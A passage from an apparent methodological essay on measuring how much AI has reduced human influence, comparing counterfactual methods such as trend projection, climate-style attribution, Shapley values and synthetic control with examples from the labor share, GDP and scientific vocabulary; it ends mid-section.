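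The study has two further limits as a baseline. The affluent are people, so a government that responds only to them makes human influence unequal but does not necessarily reduce its total. The main result also treats 1981 to 2002 as a single period, so it gives a rough level for the average citizen's influence but no trend to extend to 2022.

### Institutions that were already failing

Gilens and Page's result also supports a broader objection to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues assume that large social systems serve people fairly well, but a critic can reply that many had stopped doing so before AI arrived. The share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. In 1987, federal regulators stopped requiring broadcasters to cover controversial issues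 fairly, and they later loosened the limits on media ownership. Outlets then competed for attention with less regard for whether they informed anyone. On this view, schools, media and government came to pursue whatever was easiest to measure or most profitable rather than what they were meant to do.

The critic can also argue that this decline makes it easier for people to lose influence to AI. People who read less well, get poor information and can't influence their government will be slower to notice the loss and less able to reverse it. Institutions that already value efficiency above their original purpose will hand decisions to AI sooner.

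The examples show that some institutions were in trouble, but they are too selective to establish a general decline. They all come from one country, the literacy figures span the pandemic, and someone looking for examples of improvement could probably find those too.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about losing implicit alignment, the restraint that comes from needing people. Their argument doesn't depend on institutions having been good, and they state in a footnote that they are not claiming these systems are just or fully satisfy people. History includes slavery, famine and genocide, but even totalitarian states needed people to staff their security forces, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That dependence on people limited how bad things could get, and AI could remove it.

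Kulveit and colleagues support this by comparing states that need their citizens to different degrees. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to the public. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and invested in schooling and the rule of law. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a substantial reason why both countries later became democracies.

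This is a good answer to the claim that AI would merely continue an old decline. It is a weaker answer to the claim that weak institutions make AI more damaging, though the answer and that second claim could both be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would lower an index of human influence by 5 points in a country with strong institutions and by 12 in a country with weak ones. In the second country, the AI effect is the full 12 points, because its institutions would have been weak without AI too. Subtracting the background drift removes the damage that earlier trends did by themselves, but not the extra 7 points of damage that AI did because those trends had weakened institutions.

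## Defining the world without AI

A world without AI could be one without chatbots, or one in which no algorithm ranks videos or trades stocks. To estimate Y₀(t), the value an indicator would have today without AI, researchers must first choose one of these worlds by deciding which technology is missing, from what date, and what people do instead.

### Which technology, and since when

The narrowest common choice is to remove only generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and code. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on these systems in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but that most of the rise came too early for generative AI to explain it. Under their definition, that earlier rise is part of the no-AI baseline. A definition that included all machine learning, programs that learn patterns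 from data, might attribute some of it to AI.

The definition matters even more for cultural indicators, because recommendation systems chose much of what people watched long before 2022. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people picked 90 percent of the videos they watched without an algorithm's help in 2005, 40 percent in 2022 and 30 percent today. If the modelled world lacks only generative AI and the figure would have stayed at 40 percent, the AI effect is 10 percentage points, and the 50-point fall between 2005 and 2022 counts as background drift. If the modelled world also lacks recommendation systems and the figure would have stayed at 90 percent, the AI effect is 60 points.

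Kulveit and colleagues worry about machines making choices that people used to make, which is a reason to remove recommendation systems from the modelled world as well as generative AI. But that means reconstructing two decades in which video sites and social networks might have stayed smaller and newspapers might have kept more of their advertising. If only generative AI is removed, the reconstruction covers about four years and starts from a world that statisticians recorded in detail.

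The date from which the modelled world excludes AI can also differ between indicators. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) dates the technology from ChatGPT's arrival in 2022. A copywriter could have lost work to it within months, but data centers take longer to build. In a simulation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, the AI construction boom starts only in mid-2024.

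### What takes AI's place

An insurance company might use a chatbot to answer letters that ten clerks used to answer. Without the chatbot, it might have kept the clerks, sent the work to Manila, bought software that fills in templates, or let its customers wait. Any of these could count as the world without AI, but the company's dependence on local workers would be high in the first case and low in the others.

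The debate over how much US growth in 2025 came from AI investment shows how much the definition of the world without AI can matter. Furman calculated GDP growth in the first half of the year without investment in information-processing equipment and software. This investment made up 4 percent of GDP but 92 percent of its growth, so the rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, 2025).

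The arithmetic is correct. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent, and 8 percent of 1.6 is about 0.1. But the calculation has three problems as a description of the economy without AI: it ignores imports, removes much that isn't AI, and puts nothing in AI's place.

GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add up its spending and then subtract imports. If a company buys $100 million of servers and $75 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million, imports by $75 million and GDP by $25 million. Removing the investment but not the imports would lower GDP by $100 million, because the $75 million of imports would still be subtracted.

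Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, subtracted imports from technology investment's contribution to growth. This lowered the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 percentage point to almost 0.3, and they estimated it at 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. With imports subtracted, technology investment accounts for about 28 percent of growth in the first half of the year, instead of 92 percent. They report an average share of around 20 percent for the first nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15 percent.

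Other estimates are still further apart. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*. He said much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and Korea instead. The article also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment made up 39 percent of growth in the third quarter. The figures from Carpinelli and colleagues imply about 5 percent for that quarter.

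Some of the gap comes from what each estimate counts as AI. Rubinton and Patro consider research and development and new data centers as well as hardware and software. None of these categories isolates AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that the national accounts have no separate line for AI and that the figures for computer equipment include ordinary office machines. Software investment is about three times as large as hardware investment, and much of it would exist without AI. An estimate that removes all software investment therefore also removes spending unrelated to AI, such as spending on new payroll software.

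Furman didn't believe growth would really have stopped without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other sectors grow. Furman thought that, very roughly, this might have made up for about half of the boom's 1.5-point contribution, so growth would have been about 0.9 percent instead of 0.1.

This kind of replacement is plausible because data centers compete with the rest of the economy for loans, power and workers. Axios reports that heavy capital spending tends to raise the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. It also quotes Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee, who says employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, complain that data centers are taking all the heating and air-conditioning technicians. Without the data centers, many of those technicians would presumably be working on homes and schools.

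A year later, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated the replacement with FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Furman now removed only the part of spending on computers, communication equipment and data center construction that exceeded its 2015–2022 trend, rather than a whole category of investment. By the third quarter of 2026, that part was 1.3 percent of GDP, about half of all such spending. The simulated world without the boom therefore still has many data centers, including those that run recommendation systems.

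Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports and let the Federal Reserve adjust interest rates. Under these assumptions, the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. This is a difference in the level of GDP after about two years, so it isn't directly comparable with the shares of growth above. Imports account for almost all of the gap between the spending and its effect, so the interest rates that Furman stressed in 2025 seem to matter less than the imports that the original calculation left out.

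The effect doubles to about 0.6 percent if the stock market boom disappears as well, because households spend more when their shares are worth more. Whether to remove the boom is a judgment. Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, but some of their shares would probably have gone up without AI.

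How much other investment AI displaced is also uncertain. Private investment outside computers, communication equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. AI probably caused part of this decline by raising interest rates, but adding all 0.7 points back to the no-AI world would be wrong, since some of the projects could have failed for other reasons.

Furman's simulation leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. That is reasonable for a study of spending, but it means the simulated world without the boom still includes AI's influence on how people work. The simulation can therefore estimate GDP without the data centers, but not how much employers would need their workers if AI had never arrived.

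### How climate science defines its missing world

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because nobody can observe today's harvests in a world that hasn't warmed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, addresses it in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of its sixth assessment report. Detection, in the wording reproduced in Isipedia's *IPCC definitions*, is the "demonstration that a considered system has changed without providing reasons for the change." Attribution means identifying the causes.

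The IPCC defines an observed impact as the difference between a system's observed state and a counterfactual baseline, the state it would be in if the climate had not changed. This baseline may be constant or change over time, for example because farmers use land or water differently. Such changes correspond to background drift, and the observed impact corresponds to the AI effect with the opposite sign.

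Separating detection from attribution is useful when studying the labor share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' records are enough to detect a fall since 2000, while attributing part of it to AI requires an estimate of Y₀(t). But researchers who look for causes only after detecting a change will miss cases in which the index stayed flat because AI prevented a rise. The IPCC's previous report, from 2014, defined detection as a difference from the counterfactual baseline, so such a case would have counted as a detected impact.

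ATTRICI, a method from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, produces weather records for a world without climate change. Mengel, Treu and colleagues (2021), in *ATTRICI v1.1*, start with daily records of temperature, rainfall, wind and other variables going back to 1901. For each place and day of the year, they estimate how each variable changes with global mean temperature. In simplified form, they plot every 15 January temperature at a place against the global mean temperature that year and draw a line through the points. They then remove this trend from the local temperatures.

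After the trend is removed, an unusually hot day is still unusually hot for its time and place, but its temperature is lower if the place has warmed. A drought still happens in the same year as it did in reality. The method removes any long-term trend that goes along with global warming, whatever caused the warming, so a further step is needed to work out how much of an impact is due to human emissions.

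To estimate how climate change has affected maize yields, researchers would run a crop model twice. The first run uses the real weather and the real history of irrigation, fertilizer and crop varieties. If it reproduces recorded yields, they run the model again with ATTRICI's weather and change nothing else. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of climate change.

Isipedia explains why researchers compare the two runs with each other rather than comparing the second with recorded yields. Suppose farmers harvested 9.0 tonnes per hectare, and the model gives 8.7 with the real weather and 9.2 without climate change. Comparing the second run with the record suggests that climate change reduced the yield by 0.2 tonnes, but the model underestimates the actual yield by 0.3 tonnes. Comparing the two runs gives a loss of 0.5 tonnes, which is the better estimate if the model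 makes the same error in both runs.

Even with more than a century of data, the results can be wrong. Tibet's rainfall records show a drying trend in the early 20th century that is probably an artefact of poor data. The trend has little to do with global warming, so ATTRICI doesn't remove it properly and instead creates a false trend toward wetter weather later in the century. Undorf, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026), in *Approaches, challenges and applications of climate change impact attribution*, still list separating climate change from other causes among the things researchers need to do better.

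### Why AI is harder to remove

A version of ATTRICI for AI would need a single measure of how much AI there is, in place of global mean temperature. No agreed measure exists, and Soto and colleagues note that surveys of AI use can lead to different conclusions depending on their method. Even with a good measure, the method would remove everything that rose or fell along with AI use after 2022, including changes caused by inflation or the aftermath of the pandemic. It would also need a model that researchers don't yet have, one that reproduces the history of human influence as well as a crop model reproduces yields.

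ATTRICI leaves all causes other than warming unchanged. This works for maize as long as warming has little effect on those causes, such as irrigation, though farmers do sometimes irrigate more because it has become hotter. It is a deeper problem for a no-AI baseline, because AI has a large effect on the trends that the baseline is supposed to leave in place.

Trade is the clearest case of an observed value that AI has changed. AI-related products rose from 15 percent of US imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025, according to Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) also describe the AI boom as a powerful boost to imports of advanced equipment in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*. A baseline without AI that kept trade at its observed level would therefore still include the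 chips and servers imported for the AI boom.

If AI-related products had stayed at 15 percent of US imports and other imports had been the same, total imports in 2025 would have been about 9 percent lower. But without AI, Americans might have bought more of other foreign goods, such as cars and furniture. Furman finds that the overall trade balance has hardly changed, because the deficit grew for AI equipment and shrank for everything else.

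AI is also changing finance. Technology companies used to pay for their data centers out of their own profits, but Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that their investment began to exceed their cash flow in late 2025 and that they raised over $100 billion of new debt. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a shift toward leases, private credit and securitization, in which investors buy claims on future payments such as data center rents. The lenders and fund managers who arrange these deals gain fees and some say over what gets built. A no-AI baseline that uses the observed growth of finance would include these gains, even though they come from AI.

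AI's effects on government are harder to quantify, but AI has affected policy. The Trump administration has exempted many AI-related imports from its broad tariffs, and President Trump has cited the AI boom's contribution to growth as a reason for states not to regulate AI. A government agency could also use AI to write rules faster, so if its rulebook is longer in 2026, that growth might not have happened without AI.

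To model a world without AI, researchers can keep trade, finance and government as observed, which measures only the influence AI removes directly. Or they can estimate how all three would have developed without AI, which also counts the influence AI removes through them. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI lowers an index of human influence by 5 points directly and by another 2 points by increasing imports. The measured effect of AI is 5 points if trade is kept as observed and 7 if trade is estimated without AI. The second method fits the definition of a no-AI baseline better, because the extra 2 points would not have been lost without AI. It also takes more guesswork, because it requires estimates of both trade without AI and the effect of trade on human influence.

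### When causes interact

Attribution would still be ambiguous if AI had no effect on globalization at all, because the damage from one can depend on whether the other is present. For example, a company that wants to send work abroad has to write down exactly how to do it, and those instructions may later make the work easier to automate. Suppose that an index of human influence would have these values in four possible worlds:

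| | Without globalization | With globalization |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 56 |
| With AI | 57 | 48 |

Globalization alone reduces human influence by 4 points, and AI alone reduces it by 3. Together they reduce it by 12, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 5 points are lost only when both causes are present, so the figures don't determine how to divide them between globalization and AI.

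A no-AI baseline keeps globalization and removes AI. Its value is 56, so the AI effect is 56 − 48 = 8 points and the background drift is 60 − 56 = 4 points. These sum to the total loss of 12 because the calculation adds globalization first and AI second, which assigns to AI all 5 points that arise only when both are present. If AI is added first, it accounts for only 60 − 57 = 3 points and globalization accounts for the other 9.

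Removing each cause separately from today's world can give effects that add up to more than the total loss. Here the index has fallen by 12 points, but removing AI raises it by 8 and removing globalization raises it by 9, for a total of 17. Both figures are correct, but each includes the 5 points that the two causes produce only in combination. Interactions like this may explain a small part of why studies of the labor share's decline together account for much more than the whole decline.

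The effects of AI and globalization can also overlap. If AI takes over jobs that would otherwise have gone abroad, either one alone could cause most of the loss. Suppose the index is 60 with neither, 55 with either one and 54 with both. Removing either one then raises the index by only 1 point, although together they have lowered it by 6. A no-AI baseline would correctly show that people would be hardly better off today without AI, but AI could still lower the index by 5 points in a country that had kept its jobs at home.

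One way to avoid depending on the order is to average over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for dividing what the players in a cooperative game win together, and the result is called the Shapley value. For the figures in the table,

AI: ½ × [(60 − 57) + (56 − 48)] = ½ × (3 + 8) = 5.5

Globalization: ½ × [(60 − 56) + (57 − 48)] = ½ × (4 + 9) = 6.5

The two values add up to 12, and each cause gets half of the 5 shared points. An equal split is fair if there is no reason to treat the causes differently. The index would be 8 points higher today had AI not arrived, whereas AI's value of 5.5 doesn't match the gap between any two worlds in the table.

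Shapley values also depend on how researchers list the causes. Suppose they split globalization into trade and migration, and the 5 extra points appear only when both are present along with AI. The three causes then share those points equally, so AI gets a third of them instead of half, and its value falls from 5.5 to about 4.7.

Calculating Shapley values also requires an outcome for every combination of causes. Four causes (AI, globalization, finance and bureaucracy) give 16 possible worlds. As many as 15 of these are unobserved and would have to be estimated, compared with only one for a no-AI baseline.

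## Projecting earlier trends forward

The simplest way to estimate what today's world would be like without AI is to assume that earlier trends would have continued. A business-as-usual projection extends an indicator's past trend to the present and compares the result with the recorded value. It needs only a data series that starts well before AI does, not a country unaffected by AI or a model of the economy.

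### Making a projection

A researcher first chooses a window, a run of years that ended before AI could have affected the indicator, and fits a shape to the values in it. The shape can be a level (the window's average), a line, or a cycle that repeats the pattern of earlier recessions and recoveries. The researcher then extends the shape to the present to estimate Y₀(t), and subtracts the observed value, Y(t), from that estimate to get the AI effect.

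Suppose, with invented figures, that an index of human influence fell by half a point a year, from 95 in 2012 to 90 in 2022. Extending this trend gives 88 in 2026. If the index is actually 85 that year, the estimated AI effect is the 3-point difference. A projection that instead held the index at its 2012–2022 average of 92.5 would give an estimate of 7.5 points.

The last step is to work out how far off the projection might be. For a line fitted to n years, the standard error of the projection for year t is

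s × √[1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here s is the typical distance between the line and the recorded values, t̄ is the middle of the window, and the sum runs over the years tᵢ in the window. The 1 under the root allows for noise, which would scatter the values even if the line were exactly right. The 1/n allows for error in the line's height. The last term allows for error in its slope and grows as t moves away from the window, because a small error in slope shifts the projection much more after twenty years than after one. A 95 percent band extends about two standard errors on either side of the line.

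The band is meaningful only if the trend would have continued without AI, and no data from before AI can confirm that. The method also assumes that nothing other than AI changed the indicator's trend. If a pandemic or a new tax law did so after the window closed, the resulting change would be wrongly attributed to AI.

Finally, the window has to be free of AI. In the invented example, suppose recommendation algorithms caused 0.2 of the half-point that the index lost each year. Without them, the index would have fallen to 90.8 by 2026, and the AI effect would be 5.8 points instead of 3. A researcher who extends the line counts this early damage as background drift. An earlier window reduces this risk, but the researcher then has to extend the line further, which widens the band and gives the trend more time to break.

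### The labor share projected three ways

The Bureau of Economic Analysis series for employees' compensation as a percentage of gross domestic income goes back to 1929, which is long enough to project trends from several periods. The latest annual figure is 50.9 percent, for 2025. The table compares it with three projections, all based on periods that end in 2019 to exclude the effects of the pandemic and ChatGPT.

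| Projection | Window | Projected share in 2025 (%) | Observed share in 2025 (%) | AI effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at the 2010s level | 2010–2019 | 52.9 | 50.9 | 2.0 |
| Line with the slope since 2000 | 2000–2019 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 0.2 |
| Flat at the long-run average | 1929–2019 | 54.8 | 50.9 | 3.9 |

International Business Times puts US GDP at about $33 trillion. In an economy of that size, the long-run average implies that AI costs employees about $1.3 trillion a year, while the line implies well under $100 billion.

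Ending the line's window in 2014 instead of 2019 changes the sign of the AI effect. Labor's share fell faster in the shorter period, by 0.31 points a year instead of 0.19, so the line reaches 48.6 percent in 2025 and the effect becomes −2.3 points, as if AI had raised the share. But the decline stopped after 2014, so by 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, the line had fallen to 50.5 percent while the actual share was 53.3. That 2.8-point error explains the apparent benefit from AI in 2025.

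The long-run average is the hardest of the three projections in the table to defend. The share has exceeded it only once since 2005, in 2008, and was already 1.5 points below it by 2019. The 2010s level seems the most reasonable, since the share moved within a fairly narrow range in that decade. But more than half of the 2.0-point gap existed by 2022, when the share was 51.7 percent, and AI can't have caused much of that.

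By 2019, the end of the period it was fitted to, the line since 2000 was 1.1 points too low because the share had risen after 2014. Starting from the actual 2019 value and applying the same slope gives 52.2 percent in 2025, which raises the AI effect from 0.2 to 1.3 points.

The formula gives the original line a 95 percent band of about 2.1 points on either side, from 48.9 to 53.2 percent. The AI effect could therefore be anywhere between −2.0 and 2.3 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes that each year's error is independent of the previous year's, but the share was below the line every year from 2010 to 2015 and above it every year from 2016 to 2019. The band also assumes that a line is the right shape and 2000–2019 the right window, and changing those two choices moved the estimate by more than 6 points.

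Revisions to the data can also be larger than the effect. In September 2026 the bureau lowered the share for 2024 from 51.9 to 51.4 percent, a change more than twice the 0.2-point effect in the table. The windows come from an edition published before that revision, so some of each gap may be due to the change of edition.

The estimate can also change quickly. The share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Compared with the trend line since 2000, extended one more year, the estimated AI effect is already 1.3 points. AI may have caused some of this increase, but inflation in 2026 also lowered the share, and a projection from 2000–2019 cannot remove the effect of that inflation.

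### Comparing the share with earlier business cycles

Comparing the labor share with a past level or a trend line doesn't account for recessions, which usually raise the share before recoveries lower it again. In their June 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed economists compared the fall after the pandemic with earlier business cycles. They lined up the cycles that began in 1979, 1989, 2000, 2007 and 2019 at the quarter when unemployment was lowest, and tracked how far the four-quarter average of the labor share moved from there.

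After 2019, the share rose sharply, declined modestly and then flattened out. This path looked more like the cycles before 2000, in which the share eventually recovered, than the two cycles after 2000, in which it did not. The economists wrote that, judging by past recessions, the share would rise again only after a longer expansion.

The economists traced this fall and the two before it to changes within industries, using a shift-share decomposition. Suppose that health care and software each produce half of an economy's output, and that pay makes up 70 percent of output in health care and 40 percent in software. Pay's share of the economy's total output is then 55 percent. If software grows to 60 percent of output and pay's share in each industry stays the same, the total share falls to 52 percent because of a change between industries. If the industries instead stay the same size and pay's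 share in each drops by 3 points, the total share also falls to 52 percent, but because of a change within industries. The decomposition separates the two effects by calculating how much the total share would have changed if only the industries' sizes, or only their pay shares, had changed.

The economists applied this method to the payroll share (wages and salaries, without benefits) for 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024. The pandemic shifted output among fourteen broad sectors, but this reallocation soon subsided, whereas it had kept growing after the two earlier recessions. They concluded that the recent decline did not differ from earlier ones in its timing or in where it occurred.

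The decomposition did not test for an effect of AI, and its result is compatible with several views of AI's role. The labor share within the insurance industry falls if an insurer replaces clerks with chatbots, but it also falls if the insurer raises premiums faster than pay. The decomposition shows where a decline occurred but not why, so the within-industry declines in all three periods may have had different causes. It also ends in 2024, only two years after ChatGPT's release.

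The between-industry component was close to zero by 2024, which is evidence against one kind of AI effect. If AI had already moved a large part of the economy's output to sectors with few workers, the component should have been clearly negative. But with only fourteen sectors, a shift from newspapers to data centers could happen within a single sector and be counted as a within-industry change.

Richard Audoly, one of the economists, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be coming down "across all industries." Because some industries use AI far more than others, this pattern fits a cause that affects every employer, such as inflation, better than it fits AI. Testing this would require checking whether the share fell further where firms adopted more AI.

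It is also unclear which past cycles should serve as the no-AI baseline. Based on the cycles before 2000, the share should eventually recover, and a failure to recover could be an AI effect, but based on the two later cycles, a share that stays low is normal. Four earlier cycles are too few to settle which baseline is right or to give a useful uncertainty band.

Figures released since June fit the flattening less well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics index of the labor share fell 1.9 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026, which is a drop of about 1 percentage point in the share itself. But drops of this size also happen without AI or a recession. In 2019, the index fell 2.4 percent between the same two quarters and then partly recovered.

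### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Projection gives a much clearer result for scientific writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examines the vocabulary of 15.1 million English-language abstracts for signs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The abstracts date from 2010 to 2024 and come from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

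Kobak and colleagues took the idea from studies of excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those studies compared total deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so they did not depend on doctors recording the right cause of death. The same approach let the researchers estimate how many abstracts AI had helped to write without identifying which ones.

For each word, they calculated p, the share of a year's abstracts that contained it, and extended the change from 2021 to 2022 for two more years:

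expected share in 2024 = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

A word that appeared in 4.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 4.2 percent in 2022 should appear in 4.6 percent in 2024 if it keeps rising at the same rate. If a word was becoming rarer, the projection holds it at its 2022 level instead of extending the fall, which makes the estimate of excess use more cautious. The projection leaves out data from 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it.

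In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. For common words, the ratio is smaller but the excess covers more abstracts. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that AI had processed at least 5.2 percent of all abstracts.

Counting abstracts that contained any of a set of words raised this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of 10 common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the count misses AI-edited abstracts that contain none of these words.

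A line through two points fits them perfectly, so it gives no value for s and no uncertainty band. Kobak and colleagues instead repeated the procedure for every year from 2013 to 2023 to see how much excess appears without chatbots. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than 1 percentage point. "Ebola" and "zika" had high ratios in their epidemic years, and the pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, compared with 454 in 2024.

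The researchers also labeled each excess word as content or style, without seeing which year it came from. The pandemic's excess words were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir", while those of 2024 were almost all style words, such as "showcasing". A new disease or research topic would not explain why so many authors started using such style words.

### How long the projection stays good

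*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) extended the method to 1.2 million full papers and used a longer window, from 2018 to 2022. It also corrected for the AI-assisted papers that a simple excess misses. In December 2025, half of the abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33 percent. The excess is 17 points, but AI could only add the word to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. Dividing 17 by 67 gives an estimate that at least 25 percent of abstracts were written with AI assistance, rather than at least 17 percent.

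Using the best set of words, they estimated that 89 percent of full papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Their estimate for abstracts in 2024 was 31 percent, more than twice the earlier minimum. They attribute the difference from that and earlier estimates like it to the correction.

The correction also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the projection. In one version of the analysis, 95 percent of all papers from 2025 contained at least one marker word and the estimated AI use was 68 percent, which implies a projection that about 84 percent would have contained one without AI. If the correct projection were 90 percent, about 6 points higher, the estimate would fall by about 18 points, to 50 percent.

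Holzwarth and colleagues warn that extrapolation becomes "more tenuous" as more time passes after ChatGPT's release. People may adopt words that chatbots use often, or avoid them so that their writing doesn't look AI-generated. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are smaller and slower than those of direct editing by chatbots. Their estimates broadly agree with surveys of researchers, one of which found that more than 70 percent were using AI for writing assistance in mid-2025.

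A count of papers edited by AI must exclude authors who picked up "delves" by reading, but an estimate of how AI has changed scientific language should include them, because they would not have picked up the word in a world without AI. Neither figure measures how much influence authors have lost, since a researcher in Seoul who has a chatbot correct the English in a finished paper may have gained influence.

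### Sudden changes and slow ones

Projection works well for the excess words because their frequency rose much more, and much faster, than word frequencies ordinarily vary. Even if the projected frequency of "delves" were too low by a factor of two, the word would still be 14 times as common as expected. Hardly anything besides chatbots could have made so many biomedical authors adopt the same verbs within two years. The projection also covered only those two years, so authors' habits had little time to drift for other reasons.

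The labor share has none of these advantages. It moves by a percentage point or two for many reasons, and a fall that AI caused looks the same as one that oil prices caused.

Suppose that the share would have followed the 2000–2019 line exactly without AI, and that AI lowers it by 0.2 points a year from 2022. The share would stay inside the 95 percent band until 2035, when the total loss reached 2.6 points, because the band already extends about 2 points on each side of the line and keeps widening. By then the projection would be 16 years past the end of its window, and few people would trust it. Kulveit and colleagues expect influence to disappear gradually, so the losses they worry about most could stay inside the band for years.

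## Synthetic control: comparing with what AI has not reached

A projection wrongly attributes to AI the effects of other events, such as a pandemic, that happen after the period it is based on. Comparing with places or groups that went through the same events without AI can avoid this mistake. Usually no single place or group is similar enough, but a weighted average of several may be. This average is called a synthetic control, and its weights are chosen so that it closely tracks the affected place or group in the years before AI arrived.

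### Building a synthetic control

The standard version of the method comes from *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), in which Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated the effect of a tobacco control program in California. The paper builds on Abadie's earlier work with Javier Gardeazabal on the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country.

The unaffected units form the donor pool. Let Y(t) be the indicator in the affected unit and D₁(t), D₂(t) and so on its values in the donors. Each donor gets a weight w. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to one. Researchers choose the weights that make this sum over the years s before AI arrived as small as possible:

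Σ [Y(s) − (w₁D₁(s) + w₂D₂(s) + …)]²

They then apply the same weights to the donors' values today. The weighted sum, w₁D₁(t) + w₂D₂(t) + …, is their estimate of Y₀(t), and the AI effect is this estimate minus the observed Y(t).

Suppose that AI reaches one country at the end of 2022 and never reaches three others. The table gives invented values of an index of human influence.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
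|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected country | 92 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Donor A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Donor B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Donor C | 90 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Plain average of the donors | 90 | 89 | 88 | 84 |
| Synthetic control | 92 | 89 | 86 | 78 |

Weights of 0.6 for donor A, 0.4 for donor B and zero for donor C reproduce the affected country's index exactly in all three early years. In 2020, for example, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. The same weights give 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 75 = 78 for 2026. The observed value is 73, so the estimated AI effect is 5 points.

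A simple average of the donors would have given an effect of 11 points, because it includes donor C, where the index was rising. Extending the affected country's own trend of −3 points a year would have given 74 for 2026 and an effect of 1 point. The synthetic control fell by only 2 points a year after 2022, so something slowed the decline in the donor countries. The method assumes that it would have slowed the decline in the affected country too.

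Because the weights can't be negative and add up to one, the synthetic control always stays between the lowest and highest donor. If the affected country had started at 105, no set of weights could have matched it. A regression would have produced a baseline anyway, by extrapolating beyond the donors. A synthetic control makes the poor match visible, and Abadie and colleagues recommend not using the method then.

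Three years of matching values could be a coincidence. A match over twenty years is better evidence, because units that move together through many shocks probably respond similarly even to unmeasured forces.

### Testing it on the donors

A gap that opens after AI arrives may only mean that the synthetic control was poor. To see how large such errors usually are, researchers run a placebo test. They repeat the procedure for each donor as if AI had reached it at the end of 2022. Because AI did not reach the donors, any gap they find is an error.

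A unit that the method matched badly before 2022 will probably have a large gap afterwards as well. Researchers therefore compare units by a ratio:

mean squared gap after AI's arrival ÷ mean squared gap before it

Suppose the affected country's gap is typically 1 point before AI's arrival and 5 points after, while one donor's gap is typically 4 points before and 6 after. The donor has the larger gap in the later period, but its ratio is 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25, compared with 25 ÷ 1 = 25 for the affected country.

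If AI had no effect and every unit were equally likely to have the highest ratio, the affected country would rank first a quarter of the time with three donors, and about 2.6 percent of the time (1 in 39) with 38. Even the best possible result is therefore weak evidence when there are only three donors.

In 1988, California's voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. For comparison, Abadie and colleagues used a donor pool of 38 states that did not introduce a large program or tax increase of their own by 2000. People in those states bought an average of 114 packs each in 1988, compared with 90 in California, so a plain average was a poor match. A weighted average of Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah came to 92 packs, and was also similar to California in cigarette prices, beer consumption and numbers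 of young people.

By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in this synthetic California. The gap was unusually large compared with those in the placebo tests.

### "Delve" in podcasts

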